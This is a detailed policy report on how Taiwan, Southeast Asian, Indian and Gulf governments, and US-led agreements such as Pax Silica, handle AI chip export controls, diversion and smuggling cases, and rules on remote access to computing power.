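Checking the Entity List would not have stopped the sales, because Sophgo wasn't on it. The list-based control on AI chips could have, since it applies to any buyer in China, but it depends on the manufacturer recognising what a chip can do. TSMC makes chips from its customers' designs, and the customer decides how fast the chip will run, how to package it and where to sell it. TSMC has said its position in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final use of its products.

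US officials responded in November 2024 by ordering TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 they introduced a wider rule for all chip manufacturers and added Sophgo to the Entity List.

Under the January rule, American officials presume that a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better is a controlled AI processor. The manufacturer can overcome this presumption if an approved or authorised designer ordered the chip, or if the manufacturer or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A manufacturer can estimate the transistor count from the chip's design and size, but the performance score depends partly on choices the customer makes later.

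If a little-known Chinese company orders a phone chip with 15 billion transistors, TSMC can ship it without an AI-chip licence, provided TSMC packages the chip in Taiwan and confirms the transistor count. If the customer instead wants unpackaged dies sent to an unapproved firm in China, they are still presumed to need an AI-chip licence, because that firm could combine several dies into one powerful processor. The rule therefore makes the Sophgo route harder to repeat, but it still relies on manufacturers and packaging firms to report honestly.

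In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more after a US investigation. US law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions involved. Two months later, TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Economic Daily News, reported that TSMC had publicly denied being involved in any related investigation.

### Taiwan lists Huawei and SMIC

Taiwan controls exports under its Foreign Trade Act, through rules on Strategic High-Tech Commodities. Exporters need permits for goods on a control list modelled largely on the EU's, for certain chipmaking equipment bound for China, and for unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The economics ministry keeps a separate list of foreign organisations that require particular attention.

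In June 2025 the ministry added 601 organisations to that list, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (2025) reported that the ministry had confirmed both names. Three months earlier, Allen and Goldston had found that no American ally had publicly listed China's leading AI and chip companies, a finding that Taiwan's decision made out of date.

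Taiwanese exporters of strategic high-tech goods now need a licence before they deal with a listed organisation, and customs officers can block shipments without one. The Ministry of Economic Affairs also urged companies to check their customers and assess the risk of each transaction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economic Affairs updated strategic high technology goods export entity management*. Taiwanese companies can still apply for permission to do business with Huawei. The published description concerns exports, so the measure may not cover sales that a subsidiary makes entirely within China.

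The listing had little immediate commercial effect. Most Taiwanese technology companies that spoke to Economic Daily News declined to comment except to say that they had already reduced or stopped sales to Huawei because of American rules. TrendForce said Taiwanese makers of phones and networking equipment might benefit from Huawei's difficulties.

The legal effect is more significant. Before the listing, Taiwanese officials often had to rely on the United States to punish a company that supplied Huawei with goods outside Taiwan's technical list. They can now act under Taiwanese law, even when a product contains no American technology and so falls outside US jurisdiction. This also lets the government show that it enforces controls for its own security reasons as well as American ones.

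But the listing would not by itself have prevented the Sophgo sales, because the named customer was not Huawei. To stop similar sales, Taiwanese officials would need evidence that an unlisted buyer was acting for a listed one, or a rule that makes manufacturers examine suspicious designs. The American rule of January 2025 is closer to the second approach, and TSMC has to follow it regardless of Taiwan's own rules.

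### Limits on moving TSMC's newest processes abroad

Taiwan also controls the knowledge needed to make advanced chips. A 2022 amendment to its National Security Act created a category of "national core key technologies" and set prison sentences of up to 12 years for stealing them for a foreign power. The first list, published in December 2023, included manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres and below. These rules can cover an engineer who takes process files to a competitor, even if no machine or chip leaves Taiwan.

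Taiwan has separate rules for its companies' factories abroad. In April 2025 legislators amended the Statute for Industrial Innovation to strengthen the government's power to refuse overseas investments on national security grounds. Officials initially described an "N-1" policy that required TSMC's foreign factories to stay at least one generation behind its newest process in Taiwan. In late 2025 they described a stricter "N-2" policy with a gap of two generations.

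If Taiwan's newest chips are 2-nanometre and the previous generation is 3-nanometre, N-1 would allow a foreign factory to make 3-nanometre chips. N-2 would limit it to the 5-nanometre generation, which includes TSMC's 4-nanometre process. What TSMC can make abroad therefore depends partly on when each new generation starts in Taiwan.

These limits support American policy towards China because they make it harder for TSMC's most valuable knowledge to reach Chinese chipmakers. But they also apply to TSMC's factories in Arizona. The US government wants more advanced production in the United States, while the Taiwanese government wants the newest processes to remain in Taiwan, where they give other countries a reason to care about the island's security.

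## What do Southeast Asia, India and the Gulf states do about AI chips passing through them?

Companies in Southeast Asia, India and the Gulf make few AI processors, but they import, resell and operate large numbers of them. A Chinese company that can't buy advanced Nvidia chips directly can try to get them through a buyer in one of these places, or rent computing power from a data centre there. Most governments in these places enforce the multilateral control lists but have been reluctant to enforce American rules that go further.

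### How diversion works

Diversion usually begins with what looks like a lawful sale:

1. A company in a permitted country orders AI servers and tells the supplier that it will use them itself.
2. The supplier ships them to a warehouse or data centre. The buyer may later remove the labels, or keep dummy machines on site to satisfy inspectors.
3. A second buyer or a freight company sends the servers on, often through another country and under a false description.
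4. A customer in China receives them and pays through intermediaries, for example in Hong Kong.

Customs data alone can't show how often this happens, because customs codes group AI servers with many other computers and smugglers can misdescribe their goods. Company accounts can be misleading too. Nvidia booked 22 per cent of its sales to entities with operations in Singapore, but only about 1 per cent physically arrived there, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). The 22 per cent figure mostly reflects where customers receive their invoices, so it isn't evidence of smuggling. Some chips could still be smuggled through Singapore, since even 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 was about $1.3 billion.

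Renting servers leaves even fewer traces. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train an AI model on about 300 rented servers. The chips never left Malaysia, so customs officers had no chip export to record.

### Singapore

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act implements the multilateral export control regimes. The government "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026), but it expects local companies to take those controls into account. It issued advisories about them in April and June 2025 (Gan, *Written reply to PQ on support measures for Singapore based firms*). The April advisory warned businesses not to use their links with Singapore to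 get around other countries' controls (WorldECR, 2025).

Singapore prosecutes people for lying to suppliers. After an anonymous tip-off, police began investigating servers that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and possibly onward. They charged three men in February 2025 and later widened the case. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of the Aperia Group, a Singapore technology business, falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the servers' end user (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Police also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

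On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, a director of Superphi. They allege that Superphi and a related firm acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. The case then involved five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). For each charge, the fifth defendant faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both.

The alleged crime is deceiving a supplier, so prosecutors must prove a false statement, which limits what Singapore can punish with this charge. If a supplier sold servers knowing where they were going, the buyer might not have committed fraud under Singapore law, even though both companies had broken American rules. A company that honestly described itself as a cloud provider and rented its chips to Chinese customers might not have committed this offence either.

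### Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and India

Malaysia went further than Singapore on 14 July 2025, when its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving American-origin high-performance AI chips through Malaysia needs a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The chips weren't on Malaysia's control list, so the ministry relied on the act's catch-all clause. That clause requires exporters to notify officials at least 30 days in advance if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse an unlisted item. The ministry said this would close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

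Ten days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that American officials were drafting a rule to restrict AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia's government probably hoped to show that such a rule was unnecessary. The permit requirement covers chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, so it doesn't stop a Malaysian data centre from renting its chips to a Chinese company.

Thailand's main export control law is the Trade Controls on Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 2019, which the commerce ministry's Department of Foreign Trade administers. Thai officials could use it against an exporter who supplies a weapons programme, but it is less suited to a shipment of AI servers for a Chinese internet company. Thailand therefore relies heavily on American enforcement for ordinary commercial chips.

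Vietnam adopted a broader system in October 2025 with Decree 259 on strategic trade control. The decree covers the export, re-export, transit and transshipment of dual-use goods and of unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Vietnam also had a commercial reason to adopt it, since the United States places the country in a group that faces stricter technology controls, and the Vietnamese government has long asked to leave that group.

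India has the most established control list of the four. Exporters need permission from the Directorate General of Foreign Trade for items on the SCOMET (special chemicals, organisms, materials, equipment and technologies) list. India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017, and the list's eighth category follows Wassenaar's dual-use list. Wassenaar rates computers by how fast they do the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation, but AI processors mostly use lower precision. An Indian exporter may therefore need a licence for one AI server but not for another that trains models faster.

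Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. Trade records revealed these shipments because the exporter openly declared the goods and their destination. India doesn't apply Western sanctions on Russia, so the company had less reason to hide them.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

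The Gulf states' main obligations come from American licences. Since late 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips there. American officials worried that the chips might reach China and that Chinese companies might use Gulf data centres.

In May 2025 the US and Emirati governments agreed to develop a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the US Commerce Department, the Emirates promised to align its national security regulations with American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. Reuters reported that a preliminary version of the agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

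The first approvals for Gulf-owned companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. G42's limit was about a third of what the reported plan would have given it in one year. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish in full.

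A licence gives American officials more leverage than a promise to change local law. If G42 breaks the licence's conditions, they can refuse its next shipment. But they have less leverage over chips that have already arrived, and outsiders can't judge the requirements because they haven't seen them. The Emirates has had its own law on proliferation-sensitive goods since 2021, but American officials have relied mainly on conditions for individual buyers.

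### How many chips reach China illegally?

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the most widely cited estimate: smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Grunewald and Fist used reported deals and other indirect evidence. The range is wide largely because they also had to assume how much smuggling went undetected.

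In July 2025, the Financial Times found from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors had reached China in three months. That figure includes only documented sales.

American prosecutions show the methods more clearly than the total. The table gives the main cases that the Justice Department announced.

| Date | Alleged or admitted conduct | Route or method |
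|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Two Chinese nationals in California exported H100s and other Nvidia processors without licences | Freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia |
| November 2025 | Four people exported 400 A100s and tried to export H100s and H200s | A Florida front company; Malaysia and Thailand |
| December 2025 | A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s | False paperwork; others allegedly relabelled chips |
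| March 2026 | A co-founder of Super Micro and two others conspired to divert AI servers | A Southeast Asian buyer; dummy servers for inspectors |

The March 2026 case is by far the largest. Prosecutors allege that the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. If an eight-processor server cost $300,000 to $400,000, $510 million would have bought roughly 10,000 to 14,000 processors. Grunewald and Fist's range for all of 2024 started at 10,000. The years differ and the allegations are unproven, but the case suggests the true number is unlikely to be near the bottom of their range.

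Nvidia long disputed that smuggling was significant. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

The Senate questioned Jensen Huang because of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, and his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, one of its former executives. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said police had investigated her over possible offences involving Megaspeed, but not for espionage.

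Megaspeed's history shows how little a buyer's registered address may reveal. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) gives the following account, based on New York Times reporting. In October 2023 the United States extended its AI chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a holding entity tied to Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a newly formed Singapore company. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days after the transfer.

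Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. But it secured a commitment from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips. Suppliers didn't need a licence to sell to it because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singapore company.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire thinks the chips may have come from Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US Entity List. Companies can sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence because US export controls don't stop sales to Chinese firms inside the United States, a gap that officials in Singapore or Malaysia can't close.

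The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related firms to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the next day that Singapore would continue its own investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Singapore had been investigating the company since February 2025.

House members questioned Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and senators questioned him in public two days later. Huang said Nvidia had followed the export rules. McGuire writes that the most important question, how many chips went to China or to Chinese shell companies, remained unanswered. He sees a massive compliance failure at Nvidia but leaves investigators to determine what the company knew.

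### From three tiers to the rule of November 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have dealt with diversion by limiting how many chips most countries could import. It divided the world into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close partners could receive advanced AI chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries, including all seven discussed here, faced national limits.
- China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely excluded.

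The standard limit for each country in the middle group was 790 million points of total processing performance through 2027. An H100 scores almost 16,000, so this would have allowed about 50,000 of them. Approved data-centre companies could import more, and small orders of up to about 1,700 H100s didn't count towards the limit.

Supporters could argue that a cap works even where local enforcement is weak, because a country can't re-export chips it never received. But the cap restricted honest buyers too, and the rule put Singapore and India in a lower group than Taiwan and South Korea. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and foreign governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

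Its replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American officials consider the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the commerce secretary can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

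The five don't include India, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia or Vietnam. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for certain groups of countries, which include the two Gulf states.

The rule's second part applies worldwide and covers rented computing power. A company needs a licence to supply chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also needs one if a Chinese parent owns the customer. Officials review applications case by case.

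"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s. If a Malaysian operator rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company, the total is about 8 million points, below the threshold. If it rents out another 500 at a second site that works with the first as a single system, the total reaches about 16 million and it needs a licence. The 300 rented servers in the Wall Street Journal's report would easily have exceeded the threshold if each had held eight H100s.

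The control also applies after delivery, so an operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence if it later rents enough of them to Chinese customers. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or posts to show people online. The exemption could matter to Chinese retailers and social media companies, but officials will have to distinguish recommender systems from general AI models running on the same chips.

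Officials from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but the bureau still has to process the licences. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen the bureau issue a rule it hadn't written. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may dispute whether they broke any law before November.

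The rule includes a warning to host governments. If a country tolerates evasion, American officials may restrict its exports to the United States, require new licences for chips or downgrade its status in the export control system. They may also blacklist the companies involved.

### The Chip Security Act and proof of location

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require sellers to make it possible to check where exported AI chips are. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose among several methods, including on-site audits and location checks by electronic signal.

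Such a check can measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a trusted server in Singapore receives a reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a message, the chip can't be more than about 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a message there and back would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't make it arrive faster than light allows. The chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or another device could answer in its place.

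The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the representatives had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

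Rehman, who has no legal background, criticises the bill for allowing "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random. An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare, and the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case makes this concern more serious. Checks by signal would avoid that problem, but neither they nor audits would reveal that a Chinese company was renting a chip that had stayed in Malaysia. Detecting such rentals depends on the November rule and on data centres knowing their customers.

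Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The negotiated defence bill of 8 December includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

### What the host countries object to

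Singapore objects partly on principle. It enforces controls that many countries have agreed on, but does not want to enforce every rule that one large trading partner imposes alone. If it enforced American controls, China could ask it to enforce Chinese restrictions on rare earths too. Malaysian ministers have similarly said that their country recognises only United Nations sanctions. Malaysia's 2025 permit rule comes close to an exception because it specifically covers chips of American origin, but Malaysian officials apply it under Malaysian law.

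The new licence requirement also threatens investment. It could end Southeast Asia's data-centre boom, Garekar reported in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026). Even if American officials approve most applications, an operator that can't say when its chips will arrive may lose customers to an American company that doesn't need a licence. Experts also saw a risk to the region's reputation, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026).

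Singapore's government has asked for better terms under the rule rather than rejecting it. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, 2026). She also said that Singapore and the United States had agreed to stay in contact about the Megaspeed and Super Micro investigations (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026).

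Singapore can point to its prosecutions as evidence that it deserves such access. In *Singapore did its part in this Nvidia chips controversy* (The Straits Times, 2026), Chee Wee Kiong argues that the government took the allegations seriously and acted where the evidence justified it. American officials could reply that Megaspeed bought billions of dollars of chips before anyone stopped it, but American companies sold those chips, and American rules allowed the sales without a licence.

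Host governments can also question whether American policy is consistent. In 2026 the United States allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 directly to Chinese firms while restricting what Southeast Asian data centres could rent to them. American officials can answer that licensing, unlike smuggling, lets them choose the buyer and the quantity.

Techkoll reported on 9 December that Malaysia is building two separate national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese.

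## What do the small-group agreements commit their members to?

Singapore's government does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, yet in November 2026 it signed an American-led declaration on protecting sensitive technology. It could do both because the declaration doesn't require it to stop any particular sale. Minilateral agreements, which involve a few chosen states, can ask their members for very different things:

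- **Restrict:** require licences for particular goods, or refuse to export them
- **Consult:** talk to the others before changing the rules
- **Share information:** pass on what officials know about suspicious buyers, smuggling or shortages
- **Cooperate on supply:** invest together in mines, factories and data centres

The 2023 understanding among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands led to export controls on specific machines. Most other small-group agreements call for consultation, information sharing or investment, none of which keeps a machine out of China by itself.

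The verbs in an agreement also indicate whether it is legally binding. Governments that write "shall" in a treaty accept an obligation under international law. In a political declaration they use "intend", "encourage" or "recognise" instead, and a government that later does nothing doesn't break any law, though it may annoy its partners.

### Consulting and sharing information

The United States and the EU set up the Trade and Technology Council in 2021, and one of its ten working groups dealt with export controls. At the council's first meeting, in Pittsburgh that September, the two sides agreed on the importance of consulting each other, where appropriate, before introducing controls outside the multilateral regimes. They also planned to exchange information about risky exports and to help other countries build licensing systems. The working group asked the public for suggestions. Three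 specialists responded with general guidance in *Public Comments of Kevin Wolf, Emily Kilcrease, and Jasper Helder* (2022), but neither proposed nor opposed controls on specific items.

If American officials want to stop Chinese factories from buying a cleaning machine that a German company also makes, under the Pittsburgh statement they should first explain their plans to the European Commission. The German government, which licenses the company's exports, can still let the sales continue.

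The contacts were more useful for controls on Russia than for those on China. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU and the United States adopted similar restrictions within days, and American officials exempted EU countries from their new Foreign Direct Product Rules for Russia. That October, the United States introduced its chip controls on China without a matching European measure. The council also produced a scheme for the two sides to warn each other of chip shortages, which they extended for three years in April 2024. The council's sixth ministerial meeting, held that month, appears to have been its last.

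The United States, Japan and South Korea made a similar agreement at Camp David in August 2023. Their leaders promised to strengthen cooperation on export controls and to keep advanced technology from "being illegally exported or stolen abroad". American investigators from the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint team of the Justice and Commerce departments, would exchange information with their Japanese and South Korean counterparts. Officials from the three countries met for this purpose in Washington in April 2024. Sharing information can help a prosecutor trace a shipment through several countries, but it doesn't oblige South Korea to control a machine just because Japan does.

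The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada, and the EU takes part in its meetings. At Hiroshima in May 2023, the G7 leaders called export controls "a fundamental policy tool" and affirmed that it was important to cooperate on them for microelectronics and other technologies. They didn't agree on a list of chips or machines to keep from China.

Some of the same governments have been more specific about Russia. The United States, the EU, Japan and Britain compiled a common list, by customs code, of 50 high-priority goods that Russia needs for its weapons, with several types of chip at the top. They could agree on named goods outside the large regimes when they regarded the threat as urgent and had already given up much of their trade with Russia.

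### Cooperating on supply

American officials proposed the "Chip 4" group to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in 2022. The four account for most of the world's advanced chip design and manufacturing, so the group seemed well suited to coordinating controls. South Korea was reluctant because China and Hong Kong bought about 60 per cent of its chip exports. Its officials agreed to join talks but stressed that the group was not meant to exclude China.

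Representatives of the four held a preliminary meeting in September 2022 and a video meeting of senior officials in February 2023. They discussed how to keep chip supplies flowing in a crisis. The group has not published a charter and is not known to have produced any joint export controls.

The Quad's members are the United States, Japan, India and Australia. In 2022 they issued principles for critical technology supply chains, and in September 2024 they announced a memorandum on responding together to chip shortages. India and Australia make little of the equipment that China wants, so the Quad would be poorly suited to coordinating equipment controls. India does matter, however, as a possible route for diverted AI servers.

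### Pax Silica

The largest of these arrangements is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched on 12 December 2025. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed the original declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign.

Pax Silica's signatories want to depend less on unreliable suppliers of minerals, chips, energy and other AI inputs. The words "export controls" do not appear in the full text, published in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. In the closest passage, signatories recognise the importance of "coordinating the enforcement of our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies" from "countries or entities of concern". The word "respective" means that each government keeps its own policies.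 For AI technology, signatories also promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", which may have attracted countries that worry about American restrictions.

The Lithuanian government's website carries a milder version of the *Pax Silica Declaration*. It replaces "coordinating" enforcement with "cooperation on" enforcement, and "coercive dependencies" with "excessive dependencies". It omits the phrase "countries or entities of concern" and a paragraph recalling President Donald Trump's call for economic alliances. These changes make the declaration easier to sign for a government that doesn't want to single out China or endorse an American president. They also weaken the only passage that clearly relates to export controls.

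### Who has joined Pax Silica

ITIF counted 25 signatories to Pax Silica by August 2026. Greece, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway joined in the first half of the year (Tom's Hardware, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*). The State Department announced nine more parties at a summit on 25 June (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). The June group included the Netherlands, Germany and the EU, and Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would join that week (IO+, *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*, 2026).

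Canada and Taiwan were invited but had not signed by June. Taiwan has endorsed the declaration's principles in a separate joint statement with the United States, according to the Japanese company TIMEWELL. This connects Taiwan to the group without putting its signature beside those of governments that don't recognise it as a state.

The EU took longer to join because member states disagreed. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reported that France stopped member states from approving negotiations in March 2026. France had described Pax Silica as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour and wanted the EU to present a united front towards Washington, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*.

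The Commission needed member states' approval to sign the Pax Silica declaration. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, it assured them in writing that the declaration is "not legally binding" and that EU participation doesn't affect export controls under the Dual-Use Regulation. The Commission also promised to consult them about later meetings and changes to the initiative. It then signed on behalf of the EU, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

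### The Dutch signature

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the US chip pact in Washington on 23 June 2026. He had travelled there mainly to argue against the MATCH Act, a bill that would let American officials stop ASML from selling and servicing its less advanced machines in China. These machines account for about a fifth of ASML's expected 2026 revenue, according to Financieele Dagblad figures cited in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

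Signing the declaration was legally consistent with Sjoerdsma's statement in May that "every country is responsible for its own laws", because it doesn't commit the Netherlands to any new restriction. His government said it had waited so that it could join alongside its European partners, and the Commission signed on the same day. According to Gore-Langton, the cabinet also hoped that presenting itself as a reliable partner would help convince Congress that the existing controls on ASML were enough.

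If so, the signature had little visible effect. The negotiated US defence bill of 8 December 2026 still includes the MATCH Act's restrictions. A week earlier, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič defended Europe's controls as "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). By then the EU and the United States had both declared that they wanted to protect sensitive technology, but they still disagreed about whether Europe was already doing so.

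### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten members signed a second Pax Silica text on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. This text comes closer to export controls than the first. The State Department described it as "a common baseline and a path to act on it", according to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026).

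The signatories agreed that the "sensitive technologies" they should protect include goods, software, materials and know-how that would give a hostile buyer or thief a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. An etching machine for advanced chips would probably fit this description, but so might many other things. The description has no technical thresholds like the overlay limits in Dutch and Japanese law, so an exporter can't use it to decide whether to apply for a licence.

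The ten governments also proposed five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience. The declaration creates no trade bans or treaty-like obligations, and any specific measures depend on later decisions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. It could lead to binding export controls if the technology security group listed machines and chips to control and each government put that list into law. Neither the Netherlands nor the EU signed the declaration, so any such list would still need separate agreement with the Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports.

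In August 2026 the State Department invited applications to build the "Silicon Highway", a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama and could help with enforcement. It would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and use cryptography to verify what a shipment is. Software would flag risky cargo for inspection and speed up shipments from trusted companies, but national customs officers would still decide what passes. The system could catch a smuggler whose documents don't match, but it would be less useful against a buyer who imports servers honestly and then rents them to a Chinese company.

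The State Department offered up to $50 million for the cargo project. In March it had announced a separate $250 million fund for minerals and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that fund Congress had approved or officials had spent. It also found no confirmed recipient for the cargo project as of 17 November.

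### Export-control clauses in trade deals

The Trump administration has also asked for alignment in return for lower tariffs. Its trade deals differ sharply in how much they require.

Britain's May 2025 deal is among the mildest. The two governments "intend to cooperate" on the effective use of export controls, and they state that the deal is not legally binding. India accepted similar language in a February 2026 joint statement, which includes cooperation on export controls and investment reviews.

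The August 2025 joint statement by the EU and the United States goes a little further. The EU plans to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to avoid "technology leakage to destinations of concern". Once the requirements are in place, the United States will "endeavor to facilitate" the chip exports. The statement is political and doesn't specify which requirements the EU must adopt.

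When the Commission prepared to join Pax Silica, it treated this statement as guaranteeing the EU's access to advanced chips, although the phrase "endeavor to facilitate" is weaker than a guarantee. The Commission also said it would ask the United States to confirm that there would be no export restrictions. It had reason to want a firmer commitment, because the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted only ten of the EU's 27 members from its limits.

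The trade deal probably didn't cause the EU's 2025 additions to its common control list, because member states had accepted them three months before the joint statement.

Malaysia agreed to much stricter terms with the United States in October 2025, and Cambodia signed a similar agreement the same day. Under its agreement, Malaysia "shall" cooperate on controlling sensitive goods and align with the unilateral export controls that the United States has in force. It must also ensure that Malaysian companies don't "backfill", meaning take over sales that American companies have had to give up. The agreement refers to American rules instead of listing the goods, so what Malaysia has to control could change whenever American officials change those rules.

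For example, a Malaysian company might assemble a testing machine with no American parts and sell it to a Chinese chip factory that American suppliers can't serve. American law may not cover that sale, but the agreement would require Malaysia to stop it if the machine replaced one that American rules kept out of China.

As a penalty, the United States can bring back higher tariffs if the two governments fail to settle a dispute. This threat weakened in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind those tariffs did not authorise them. American officials can still use other tariff laws, but these generally require an investigation or impose other limits. The agreement also takes effect only after both governments complete their domestic procedures and notify each other, and it is unclear whether they have.

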